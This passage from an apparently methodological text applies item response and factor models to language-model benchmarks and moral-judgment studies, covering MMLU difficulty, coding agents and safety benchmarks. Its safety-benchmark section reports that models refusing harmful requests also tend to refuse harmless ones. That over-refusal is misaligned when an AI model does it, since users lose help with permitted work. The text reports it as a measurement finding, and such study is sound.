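Researchers have fitted parts of the worked example's equation to real answers, mostly from exams and coding tests. In the largest of these studies, an audit of MMLU, Paquin and Jain compared features of each question's text with a baseline of word count and readability.

### What makes an exam question hard

For the audit, Paquin and Jain first fitted a two-parameter model to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models to estimate the difficulty of each of the 14,042 questions. They then regressed the difficulties on nine features that a program can extract from the question, such as the rarity of its words, the length of its longest chain of reasoning and the share of words that name people, places or other entities. The features explained 3.6% of the variance in difficulty.

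That is less weak than it sounds, because little of the difficulty can be predicted from the text. Paquin and Jain ran the whole question and its answer options through a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. A regression on those numbers explained only 12.7% of the variation in difficulty on held-out questions. They call this a ceiling, though a larger encoder might raise it. Eight features of the answer options explained 6.8%, twice as much as nine features of the question. Questions are harder when the best wrong option resembles the right one.

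The explained share was 70% in the invented moral study, whose stories were built around the features. MMLU's questions and moral dilemmas collected from the internet were not written that way, so an analyst who codes the features of collected dilemmas afterwards should expect an explained share closer to MMLU's.

Paquin and Jain also tested whether the features have the same weights in science and mathematics as in other subjects. If every question counts as independent evidence, five of the nine weights differ between the two groups. But questions on one subject share a topic, a source and a style, so the effective sample size is closer to MMLU's 57 subjects than to its 14,042 questions. When they resampled whole subjects, only one of the nine differences remained, and the p-value for the joint test of all nine rose from 2 × 10⁻²⁵ to 0.06. The remaining difference was for named entities,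 which make science and mathematics questions harder (a standardised weight of 0.14) but have almost no effect elsewhere (0.001).

Regressing estimated difficulties on features treats the difficulties as if they were known exactly. This matters little with 1,000 respondents per question, but it would matter with a dozen. Paquin and Jain tried to estimate the difficulties and the feature effects in one model and report that they failed. The item error terms had an estimated standard deviation of 4.93, more than twice that of the difficulties (2.24), and running the fitting program for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine differences between domains. They think the error terms, one for each of 14,042 questions, absorbed what the features would otherwise explain. The fast approximate method they used may also have contributed, since Bulut fitted a model with task features and an error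 term for each of 500 coding tasks without such trouble.

### How much of a coding agent is the language model?

Bulut analyzed 166 public runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The task feature, the software project each problem came from, explained 7% of the variance in difficulty. Bulut also split the agents' ability into three terms. The table gives the variance of each term, with its share in brackets.

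| Runs | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 1.66 (53%) | 1.19 (38%) | 0.29 (9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed core of 35 | 5.11 (81%) | 0.85 (14%) | 0.31 (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 2.40 (88%) | 0.22 (8%) | 0.10 (4%) |

Bulut obtained the crossed core by repeatedly removing runs whose language model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one language model. This left ten language models, each run in at least two scaffolds, and ten scaffolds, each run with at least two of those models.

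Bulut attributes the difference between the first two rows to confounding. Suppose an agent is 2 logits better than average, and neither its language model nor its scaffold appears in any other run. The data then show only that the three terms add up to 2. The statistical model divides the 2 logits in proportion to the terms' variances, giving about 1.06 to the language model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, whatever their true values are. Most runs on the full leaderboard are close to this situation.

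However, confounding can't be the whole explanation. Attributing variance to language models instead of scaffolds should leave the total roughly unchanged, but the total doubles from 3.1 to 6.3. The scaffold variance falls only a little, while the variance between language models triples. If the variance between language models had stayed at 1.66, its share in the core would be 59%. So the core probably also contains a more varied set of language models, or ten models are too few for a good estimate. The 95% intervals in the core are 54% to 93% for the language model's share and 2% to 39% for the scaffold's, which barely exclude the split for the full leaderboard.

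Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, provides better evidence. More than half of its 55 language models appear in several scaffolds, and the interval for the language model's share is 82% to 93%. Its tasks and agents differ from those of SWE-bench Verified, so it can't determine the split between language model and scaffold there, but it makes a large scaffold share less believable. On both leaderboards, the teams chose which language model to combine with which scaffold, so Bulut doesn't interpret any of the effects as causal. A study of moral judgments can avoid this problem more easily, because running every language model under every system prompt or reasoning setting costs little.

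Two result files were corrupted, and one of them marked every task as unresolved for an agent that had reported solving 69.6%. Leaving both files in the analysis raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because a run that fails every task looks like an extremely bad match between language model and scaffold. In a moral study, a program that misreads one language model's replies could just as convincingly make that model's moral judgments look unusual.

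### Scales that don't depend on other respondents

Zhou and colleagues base the difficulty of each question on written rubrics instead of on answers. A language model rates the question from 0 to "5+" on 18 scales, which cover 11 general capabilities, five areas of knowledge and two complications, such as how unusual the question is. For example, in a well-known test of false belief, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is where she left it. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

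The researchers rated 16,108 questions in this way and gave them to 15 language models. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they grouped the questions by their level on the logical reasoning scale, left out those that demand a higher level on any other scale, and plotted how often the model succeeded at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The levels are defined relative to the human population, so they don't shift when better AI systems appear.

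Zhou and colleagues compare their table of ratings to the feature table of the linear logistic test model (LLTM), but they list several differences.

| | LLTM | General demand scales |
|---|---|---|
| Source of an item's difficulty | The respondents' answers | Written rubrics |
| How features combine | In a weighted sum | They don't; each scale has its own curve |
| Result for each respondent | One ability | Eighteen abilities |
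| Effect of adding respondents | May change every weight | None |

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) also uses rubrics and describes its definition of difficulty as fundamentally different from the one in item response theory.

Estimates of a question's difficulty do depend on which models answer it. When Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of MMLU's questions from 99 early models and again from 606 recent ones, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. But Zhou and colleagues concede that their demand-scale curves are affected by which demands tend to occur together in the questions, and the curves may be poorly calibrated where few questions test one ability alone.

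An analyst of moral verdicts can get both weights and independence by estimating each respondent's weights separately, as suggested earlier for small samples. The demand scales don't apply to verdicts, because they describe success on a task, and Zhou and colleagues accepted only tasks with an objectively correct answer.

### Groups of language models discussing dilemmas

The closest published models of moral answers are in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. Six language models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a norm for the greater good. Each did so alone, and also after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. The researchers fitted an ordinal mixed model to the ratings:

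logit P(rating of dilemma i ≤ k) = κₖ − β · group + b₀ᵢ + b₁ᵢ · repetition

The κₖ are the cut points between ratings, b₀ᵢ is how much more or less acceptable dilemma i is than average, and b₁ᵢ lets the effect of repetition vary by dilemma. The estimate of β was 0.31, so discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4.

A second version added a moral feature, whether the harm is personal (pushing someone) or impersonal (flipping a switch), and its interaction with the group condition. Discussion raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.59 in personal dilemmas but had no significant effect in impersonal ones. This is in most respects an explanatory model of moral judgments, since it has a coded feature, an experimental condition, an interaction and random effects for the dilemmas.

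The equation has no term for the language model, though. It pools the answers of six models as if they came from one, so the standard error of 0.05 for β leaves out the differences between them. Separate estimates for the six range from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. If we treat these six as a sample of language models, their average has a standard error of about 0.17, and even that is optimistic because three of the six are Alibaba's Qwen models. The equation also doesn't account for the influence that ratings from the same discussion have on each other. All six estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is credible for these models, but its size in a seventh model is very uncertain.

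The paper's explanation of the shift is harder to rely on. The paper defines one type of scenario as those where acting brings the best outcome and respects the norm, but later describes the same type as having the worst overall outcomes.

### Few respondents, many answers

Item response theory was developed around tests that have perhaps fifty questions and are taken by thousands of people. Studies of language models usually have few respondents and many questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answer tables modelled on six benchmarks and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut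 reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 respondents too few to recover item parameters well. Most of the moral experiments described so far had fewer than 30 respondents.

Asking the same respondents more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the weight of intention varies between respondents with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one pass through the items measures a respondent's weight with a standard error of 1.0. With R respondents and n passes, the standard error of the average weight is √((0.8² + 1.0²/n) / R).

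| | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 respondents | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 40 respondents | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Forty respondents who each answer once give a better estimate than ten who each answer a hundred times, even though they give one twenty-fifth as many answers. Repeats reduce only the noise in each respondent's own weight, and about ten passes remove almost all of that noise.

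Asking a model the same item repeatedly helps more when its answers are more random. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation shift the judgments of 12 language models. Differences between models accounted for 2.6% of the variance, differences between items for 6.6%, and variation within the same combination of model and item for about 91%, so repeats are worthwhile in that setting. A language model that always picks its most probable word will give nearly the same answer every time, so repeats add almost no information.

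Such near-deterministic answers cause a second problem. If every respondent condemns every deliberate harm and excuses every accident, a larger weight for intention always fits the data better, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. In practice, the fitting program stops at a huge number with an even larger standard error. The tester needs stories that divide judgments more evenly, or a prior that rules out implausibly large weights.

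*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how acceptable language models find conditional statements, also treats repeated samples as a population, counting each sampling run of a language model as a "respondent". Because the researchers fitted each language model separately, this is a fair way to describe one model at a time. They had to drop the random slopes because the fits were degenerate. This is unsurprising, since runs of one model differ only by chance and there is little variation in slopes to estimate.

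Even distinct language models aren't independent. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit reduce to 869 once exact duplicates are gone, and to 50 combinations of model family and size. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which looks inside networks for the components behind moral answers, covers 14 models. These are seven models from three families, each before and after instruction tuning. Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information:

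effective number = R / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of respondents per family, and ρ is the correlation between respondents in the same family. If forty respondents belong to eight families of five, and their estimated intention weights correlate at 0.75 within a family, they provide only as much information as ten independent respondents.

Models from the same family resemble each other on particular questions as well as in their overall scores. Paquin and Jain compared three model families with Llama models of similar ability and found moderate or large differential item functioning in between 30% and 45% of MMLU's questions. One developer's models could likewise share a response to a moral story that no other models give.

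### Duplicates, families and priors

The simplest remedy is to remove exact copies before fitting anything. Paquin and Jain repeated part of their analysis on the 869 distinct models and found nearly the same correlations. They conclude that the duplicates had inflated the statistical significance rather than the size of the effects.

Models in the same family differ, so keeping only one per family would discard information. It is better to keep them all and add a family term, so that each respondent's readiness to condemn, and ideally its intention weight, is the sum of a family part and an individual part. Estimating the variance between families with any confidence requires more than a handful of them. With only three or four developers, it is more honest to leave out one developer at a time and report how much the weights change.

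Another option is to resample whole clusters. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, refits the model to each draw, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. The same logic applies to items. In the MMLU audit, correcting for the clustering of questions by subject raised the standard errors of the weights by a median factor of 1.65. A moral test with twenty versions of each of ten stories needs a similar correction.

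Priors help with sparse and lopsided answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open language models grade pupils' answers to science questions. Each pupil's answer is an item, and a language model succeeds if it gives the same grade as an expert. Several answers belong to the same science question, so the equation has an extra term:

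logit P(model i grades answer j correctly) = θᵢ − bⱼ + u

The term u is model i's deviation on the science question that answer j belongs to. It serves the same purpose as a term for a respondent's peculiar reaction to one story. Cong and colleagues penalised large values of all three parameters, which is mathematically the same as using normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 for abilities and difficulties and about 0.45 for the deviations. Without these penalties, an answer that all 17 models graded correctly would have a difficulty of minus infinity. With them, its difficulty looks ordinary but depends as much on the prior as on the data.

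### Simulating from the fitted model

An analyst can find out how much a small sample allows by running the study on artificial respondents. The procedure, called parameter recovery, has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the real answers.
2. Treat the estimates as the truth and generate a new table of answers from them, with the same numbers of respondents and items and the same gaps.
3. Refit the model to the artificial table.
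4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the data, and repeat many times.

Cong and colleagues did this for their 17 graders. The recovered abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.999, but the recovered difficulties correlated at only about 0.90. Each ability was estimated from thousands of answers, and each difficulty from 17. A small study of moral judgments can therefore describe its respondents much better than it can describe any single story, which is a reason to rely on features shared by many stories.

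Bulut simulated leaderboards with different designs to see what improves the estimates. Running a larger share of the possible pairs of language model and scaffold helped more than testing 500 tasks instead of 200, which helped little. Scaffold effects were hardest to recover when scaffolds differed little and pairs differed a lot. In that case, the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.57.

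Good recovery doesn't show that the model is right, because the artificial answers are generated from it. If related models share a quirk that the equation leaves out, the artificial respondents won't have it. A recovery check may also miss a bad design. In the worked example, a programming error printed "wrong" first in every deliberate version, which made the columns for intention and printing order identical. The software drops one of them and gives intention a weight of 2.8. Simulating from that estimate and refitting returns 2.8 again, so recovery seems perfect. Before collecting any real answers, the analyst could have caught the error by simulating with chosen weights, such as 2.2 for intention and 0.6 for printing order, and finding that no fit could return them.

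Splitting the real data is a useful complement, but it can overstate how stable the difficulties are, because random halves contain models from the same families. The difficulties correlated at 0.79 between two random halves of Cong and colleagues' 17 models, and at 0.99 between random halves of 500 models in the MMLU audit. The correlation of 0.83 between early and recent models is a better guide to how the difficulties would hold up with new models. A stricter split puts each family entirely in one half.

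Simulation can also show what the data would look like if a suspected effect didn't exist. Paquin and Jain estimated, for each language model, how steeply its accuracy in science and mathematics fell as questions required longer reasoning. This slope correlated with the model's ability at −0.77, which seemed to show that longer reasoning reduced accuracy more in better models. But when they simulated answers without this effect and ran the same analysis, the correlation was −0.90. Weak models guess on many questions, so their accuracy is already near 25% and can't fall much further. With guessing included in the response model, a small effect remained, at −0.09 in log-odds per standard deviation of reasoning length per unit of ability.

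Estimating each respondent's sensitivity to intention in percentage points and correlating it with readiness to condemn creates the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark with 81 models and 398 items, used simulation similarly. Before flagging an item as biased against one group of models, the audit generated 5,000 tables without any such bias to measure how large a difference chance alone produces.

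### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have fitted a full explanatory item response model to language models' moral judgments, though several come close. A full model would need coded moral features, coded form features and a term for each language model.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical model with the right structure. It treats each language model as one participant alongside the human ones, gives participants and items random intercepts, and lets the effect of the prompt differ between people and language models. But it predicts whether answers to reasoning problems are correct. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) studies moral judgments, namely whether people and language models consider a division of resources fair. Its model of fairness judgments has random intercepts for the human participants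 and the scenarios. Another model, fitted separately to each language model, predicts whether that language model agrees with people.

| Study | Outcome | Coded feature | Term for each language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Coding success | Software project | Yes |
| *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* | Correct reasoning | Prompt and type of problem | Yes |
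| *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* | Acceptability of breaking a norm | Personal or impersonal harm | No |
| Sauter and Schirmer, human survey | Choice to break a rule | Added context | No, respondents are people |
| *Fair Like Us?* | Fairness | Notion of fairness | No, separate fits |

Most moral testing of language models has used other methods. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists mainly instruments developed for people, such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Defining Issues Test. It reports that results on the Defining Issues Test get considerably worse when the language or the prompt changes. An explanatory model could measure that dependence as a form weight.

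The gap is due more to a lack of effort than to a lack of data or software. Romero and colleagues have released their rubrics and annotated questions for 28 traits, which others could use as item features. The answers that Sauter and Schirmer collected are an even better starting point, because their design crosses context with question form and option order for every language model. An analyst could use those answers to estimate the weights of context, form and order in one equation, with random slopes for the respondents and a term for each developer. The analyst still couldn't estimate the weights of intention or severity, because the dilemmas don't vary them.

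## What factor analysis finds and misses

An analyst has to choose which features of a story might matter before fitting an explanatory model, but not before running a factor analysis. Factor analysis finds groups of items whose scores tend to rise and fall together across respondents, and attributes each group to an unobserved trait called a factor. Thurstone, who scaled the seriousness of offenses in 1927, helped pioneer the method. Psychologists identified the five main dimensions of personality largely through factor analysis, and several teams now apply it to language models.

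### Factors and loadings

Suppose people rate how wrong it is to hit a stranger, mock a child, burn a flag and insult a judge. People who are harsh on hitting are usually harsh on mocking too, and people who are harsh on flag burning are usually harsh on insulting the judge, but ratings of one pair poorly predict ratings of the other. Two factors can then account for all six correlations between the four sets of ratings. The analyst might name them concern for harm and respect for authority.

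Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write the general model as:

y = ν + Λη + ε

Here y lists one respondent's scores on all the items, ν contains the average score on each item, η contains the respondent's position on each factor, and ε is whatever the factors leave unexplained. Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each item (row) responds to each factor (column). If hitting and mocking have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and 0 on the other, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. The fitting program searches for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible.

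In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor. The solution is not unique, because the analyst can rotate the factors like the axes of a graph without changing the fit, and usually picks the rotation that is easiest to interpret. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which items load on which factor and tests how well that structure fits. For yes-or-no answers, multidimensional item response models do the same job on the log-odds scale:

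logit P(respondent r condemns item i) = aᵢ₁θᵣ₁ + aᵢ₂θᵣ₂ + … + dᵢ

The discriminations a are the loadings, and d is the item's intercept. With a single trait, this is the two-parameter model.

### An effect that every respondent shares

In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two parts of validating a test. Construct representation concerns what makes items differ, such as the mental steps a hard puzzle requires. Nomothetic span concerns how respondents differ and what those differences correlate with. The linear logistic test model addresses construct representation, and factor analysis addresses nomothetic span.

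Factor analysis can miss an influence that dominates every respondent's verdicts. Suppose twenty respondents all add two logits of condemnation when an act is deliberate. A typical respondent who condemns an act 27% of the time when it is accidental would then condemn it 73% of the time when it is deliberate. Factor analysis would still find no intention factor, because it uses each respondent's distance from the item's average, and a shift that everyone shares is part of that average.

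The invented house-sitter study shows how differences between respondents in the weight of intention would make the factor appear. In the study's final fit, that weight had a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 across respondents. The table gives the correlation across respondents between the log-odds for two items, first with that variation and then with every respondent's weight set to 2.2.

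| Two items that | Weights vary | Same weight for all |
|---|---|---|
| Have the same codes on all three moral features | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Differ only in intention | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Factor analysis finds an intention factor only when respondents differ in how much weight they give intention. If they all give it the same weight, judgments of a deliberate act correlate as strongly with judgments of an accident as with judgments of another deliberate act. When the weights vary, the correlations would be exactly the same if the average weight were zero, with half the respondents harsher on deliberate acts and half harsher on accidents. A factor's size therefore reflects how much respondents disagree about a feature and does not depend on the feature's average influence.

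(An analyst who correlates percentages instead of log-odds may still see a faint intention factor. Saturation makes items with similar averages correlate more strongly, and deliberate acts have similar averages.)

### Random slopes as factors

The explanatory model and the factor model are closely related. Leaving out the form features and the story error, the equation for the house-sitter study splits into two brackets:

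logit P = [w₀ + Σₖ wₖmᵢₖ + εᵢ] + [θᵣ + Σₖ uₖᵣmᵢₖ]

The first bracket is the same for every respondent and corresponds to the intercept d. The second is a set of factors. The general trait θ loads 1 on every item, and respondent r's deviation on intention, u, loads ½ on deliberate acts and −½ on accidents. So an explanatory model with random slopes is a confirmatory factor model whose loadings are taken from the feature table. The explanatory model also explains the intercepts, which factor analysis treats as 96 unrelated numbers.

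Fixing the loadings greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. An exploratory model with four factors and 96 items has 384 loadings, minus a few set by the choice of rotation, and twenty respondents are too few to estimate them. The explanatory model estimates only the variances of the four factors. However, it is less flexible, because it assumes that a respondent's concern with intention affects their judgments of all deliberate acts equally.

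Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 language models on six capability benchmarks with a bifactor model, in which every item loads on one general factor and on one factor for its own benchmark. They estimated these loadings from the answers but predicted the factors from properties of the language models. They also included a random effect for each model's contributor, because many models were variants of a few originals. A tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05 units and had little effect on most of the benchmark factors. Researchers could build a moral version with one factor for general readiness to condemn and one for each kind of norm, and test which factors change when reasoning is switched on.

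### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest factor analysis of safety tests. They estimated a single ability for each of 134 language models on each of eight benchmarks, then factor-analysed the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
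| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | By language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By matching strings of text |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and it rewards answering them. Models' abilities on it correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too, a trade-off that separate benchmark scores don't make obvious. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

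Each factor has its own way of scoring answers, shown in the last column of the table, and this could also explain the grouping. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so by its content it belongs with HarmBench, but it shares a factor with the only other benchmark scored by string matching. A model that refuses in unusual words could do badly on both for that reason alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings and not necessarily validated constructs. Refusal strictness is the most convincing of the three factors, since a quirk of the judges would not easily produce the reversed loading of OR-Bench-Hard.

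The number of factors is also uncertain. Two of the usual criteria gave three factors, another gave two, and one measure of fit was poor for every solution. When the researchers fitted a multidimensional item response model directly to 5,055 items, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out language models, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped much less. They firmly conclude only that there are at least two factors.

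### One trait or several on HarmBench

A single benchmark can contain several dimensions too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested whether one trait, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain results on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of its datasets seemed to target that trait, but on three, almost every language model passed almost every item, leaving only HarmBench to analyze. A response passed only if two judge models gave it a perfect score.

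HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this for five random splits. The last column below converts the log loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the actual result.

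| Model | Traits | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| One trait for each type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One trait for each kind of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The figure of 0.470 overstates the case against a single trait. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The reported fit statistics imply that it fitted the data much worse, so the approximate fitting method must have missed the best solution. The three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing each item, is the fair comparison. A model with three named traits still outperforms it in every split, by an average of 0.064.

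Confirmatory models, whose traits are named in advance, also predicted better than exploratory models, even though the exploratory models had more parameters (2,631 versus 1,039 with three traits). With only 81 respondents, specifying which items belong together helped more than estimating the groupings from the data. An analyst who has moral verdicts from only twenty respondents has even more reason to rely on a feature table.

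Most of the separation came from copyright. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. This is plausibly because, as the paper argues, reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the language model memorized it, regardless of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the log loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single trait therefore describes refusal of dangerous requests fairly well, but it is a poor summary of the whole benchmark.

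### Equal scores, different answers

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* also tested for differential item functioning between groups of language models. The main test, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts respondents into bands by their estimated trait and compares the groups only within each band. The counts below are invented, and cover one moral item and models from two developers, P and Q.

| Band | P condemns | P excuses | Q condemns | Q excuses |
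|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Strict | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Within each band, the odds ratio is P's condemnations times Q's excuses, divided by P's excuses times Q's condemnations, which is 12/4 = 3 in both bands. To combine the bands, the procedure divides each numerator and denominator by the number of respondents in its band, then divides the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. The combined ratio here is also 3. Among models with the same general readiness to condemn, the odds of condemning this act are three times as high for P's models as for Q's.

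The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When it matched them on a single HarmBench score, the procedure flagged 13 items and a logistic regression flagged 17. When it matched them separately on each type of request, they flagged only 1 and 2, respectively. Comparing closed and open models produced no flags, even though their pass rates were 78% and 51%, because a difference in overall pass rate is not in itself differential item functioning.

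The developers' models may still differ on particular items, because matching models on separate scores can hide real differences between developers. The audit includes the same caveat. Suppose P's models give intention a weight of 3, Q's give it a weight of 1, and both have the same overall tendency to condemn. P's models then condemn deliberate acts more often than Q's and accidents less often, so the test flags items of both kinds. If the tester matches the models on deliberate acts and on accidents separately, every flag disappears, although the difference in weights is real. The groups are also small, and models from one developer resemble one another, which may inflate the original count.

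An explanatory model estimates this difference as one number, the coefficient of the interaction between developer and intention, whereas the item-by-item test produces a list of flagged items that someone still has to interpret.

### What the rows represent

Factors describe differences between the rows of a table, so their meaning depends on what the rows are. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 27 trolley problems under ten instructions, such as to follow utilitarianism or put family first. They then applied principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, to the decisions on six of the dilemmas. The first component ran from family obligations to concern for consequences, and the second reflected willingness to make a personal sacrifice.

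Each point on this map is one of the ten instructions, so the components show how the instructions differ in their effects, not the models' moral dimensions. A different set of ten instructions would produce different components. The same 3,780 answers could show how the language models differ if each row were a model instead of an instruction, but with 14 models the analysis would be rough.

In *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), the rows are people, who choose the less ethical of two everyday actions. Inspired by moral foundations theory, the researchers tested whether a few underlying concerns explain how annotators differ. They had 1,000 additional people answer the same 20 pairs and fitted exploratory models with varying numbers of traits. The traits explained little beyond what each pair's average already predicted. The researchers suggest that the choices were hard because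 the actions were paired at random and were often unrelated.

They also set a strict standard by comparing each model with a saturated one, which gives every pattern of answers its observed frequency. Twenty two-way choices allow more than a million patterns, so many of the 1,000 annotators probably gave a unique pattern, and the saturated model largely memorized their answers. Even the true model would have fit poorly by comparison. Held-out prediction, as in the HarmBench audit, would have been a better test. Annotators can also share standards without producing a factor, because unanimous answers add nothing to one. On one pair, for example, all five original annotators thought it worse to order more food than everyone else on another person's bill than to threaten a harasser at a poker table.

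### Do human factors reappear in language models?

Several studies have compared the factors in language models' questionnaire answers with those found in people. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), each of 37 language models simulated a sample of survey respondents, so each row of the data is a simulated person. On a questionnaire about work performance, the loadings resembled the human ones, with an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and random groupings scored 0.37. On a questionnaire about work engagement, ten models did no better than chance, including one with a similarity of 0.86. The simulated people were also too uniform. Subscales that should be distinct overlapped too strongly in 67% of cases, compared with 33% (4 of 12) in the human data.

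High similarity or good fit therefore counts as evidence only if it exceeds what a random grouping produces. This comparison is the factor-analysis equivalent of the shuffled-feature test. Hardy and colleagues found the same problem in their capability benchmarks, where flexible factor models could still fit well after they assigned items to benchmarks at random.

Other results give less support for a human-like factor structure in language models' answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that factor models derived from human data fit language models' personality answers poorly, although values inferred from free text largely reproduced a well-known arrangement of values found in people. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had five language models generate answers to a survey on how students manage their own learning, for which theory predicts five factors. The number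 of factors extracted ranged from four for Gemini to seven for LLaMa, and for three of the five models, reverse-coded items did not group with the rest of their scale.

When the rows are different language models, one dimension tends to dominate. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a single main dimension of variation among 50 models across 45 questionnaires. The results of Meyer and colleagues suggest that response bias can produce a false factor like this. A questionnaire written for language models may avoid some of these problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors, one of which, responsiveness, had an internal consistency of 0.97. But the models' scores did not match their behaviour well, so even a very consistent factor can be a poor guide to what a model does. The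 study used half of its runs to find the factors and the other half to confirm them. Because the same 25 models appear in both halves, this tests whether the factors are repeatable, not whether they would hold for new models.

The usual human grouping of moral foundations sets care, fairness and liberty against loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis found that language models rely on different foundations from one another, and that these differences grow with capability, so a factor analysis has variation to work with. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for the human grouping inside open models by training a detector for each foundation on their internal activations and comparing the detectors' directions. The grouping didn't appear, but the test could hardly have detected it, because six foundations split into two groups of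 three in only ten ways, which makes 0.1 the smallest possible p-value. Even a clear result would have shown how one model represents the foundations, not how models differ in their verdicts.

### Finding what nobody coded

Factor methods have one great advantage over a feature table: they can reveal a dimension that nobody thought to code. The latent space item response model is especially useful for this because an analyst can add it to an explanatory model and see what is left. It gives every respondent and every item a position on a map:

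logit P(respondent r answers item i correctly) = θᵣ + βᵢ − distance(r, i)

Here β is the item's easiness. Items that lie close together favour the same respondents. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* fitted such a map to 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. In several tasks, the questions fell into two clusters, one containing those whose correct answer was "yes" and the other those whose correct answer was "no". In a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, as a model that always answered "yes" would, and another model did the reverse.

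The researchers then coded the correct answer as a feature, giving each model a separate effect for each answer. They refitted the map and measured how far neighbouring questions still shared an answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For yes-or-no questions, the measure fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the effects could differ between tasks. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map to the task and answer effects still improved predictions, lowering the held-out log loss from 0.354 to 0.332.

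An analyst of moral verdicts could follow the same steps, first fitting intention, severity, norm type and the form features with random slopes, then adding the map. If held-out predictions don't improve, the coded features already capture most of the ways in which respondents differ. If they do improve, the analyst can use the clusters to choose what to code next. For example, stories with animal victims might cluster together, as might stories in which the agent apologizes. The analyst would then need to test the new feature on new stories. A map based on twenty respondents would be much less certain than one based on 1,348.

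Coding a form effect in the statistical model does not work as well as removing it from the test. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ranked 17 language models once by scoring answer labels such as "A" and "B" and once by scoring the full text of unlabelled options. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after the researchers added label effects to the statistical model and left them out of the scores.

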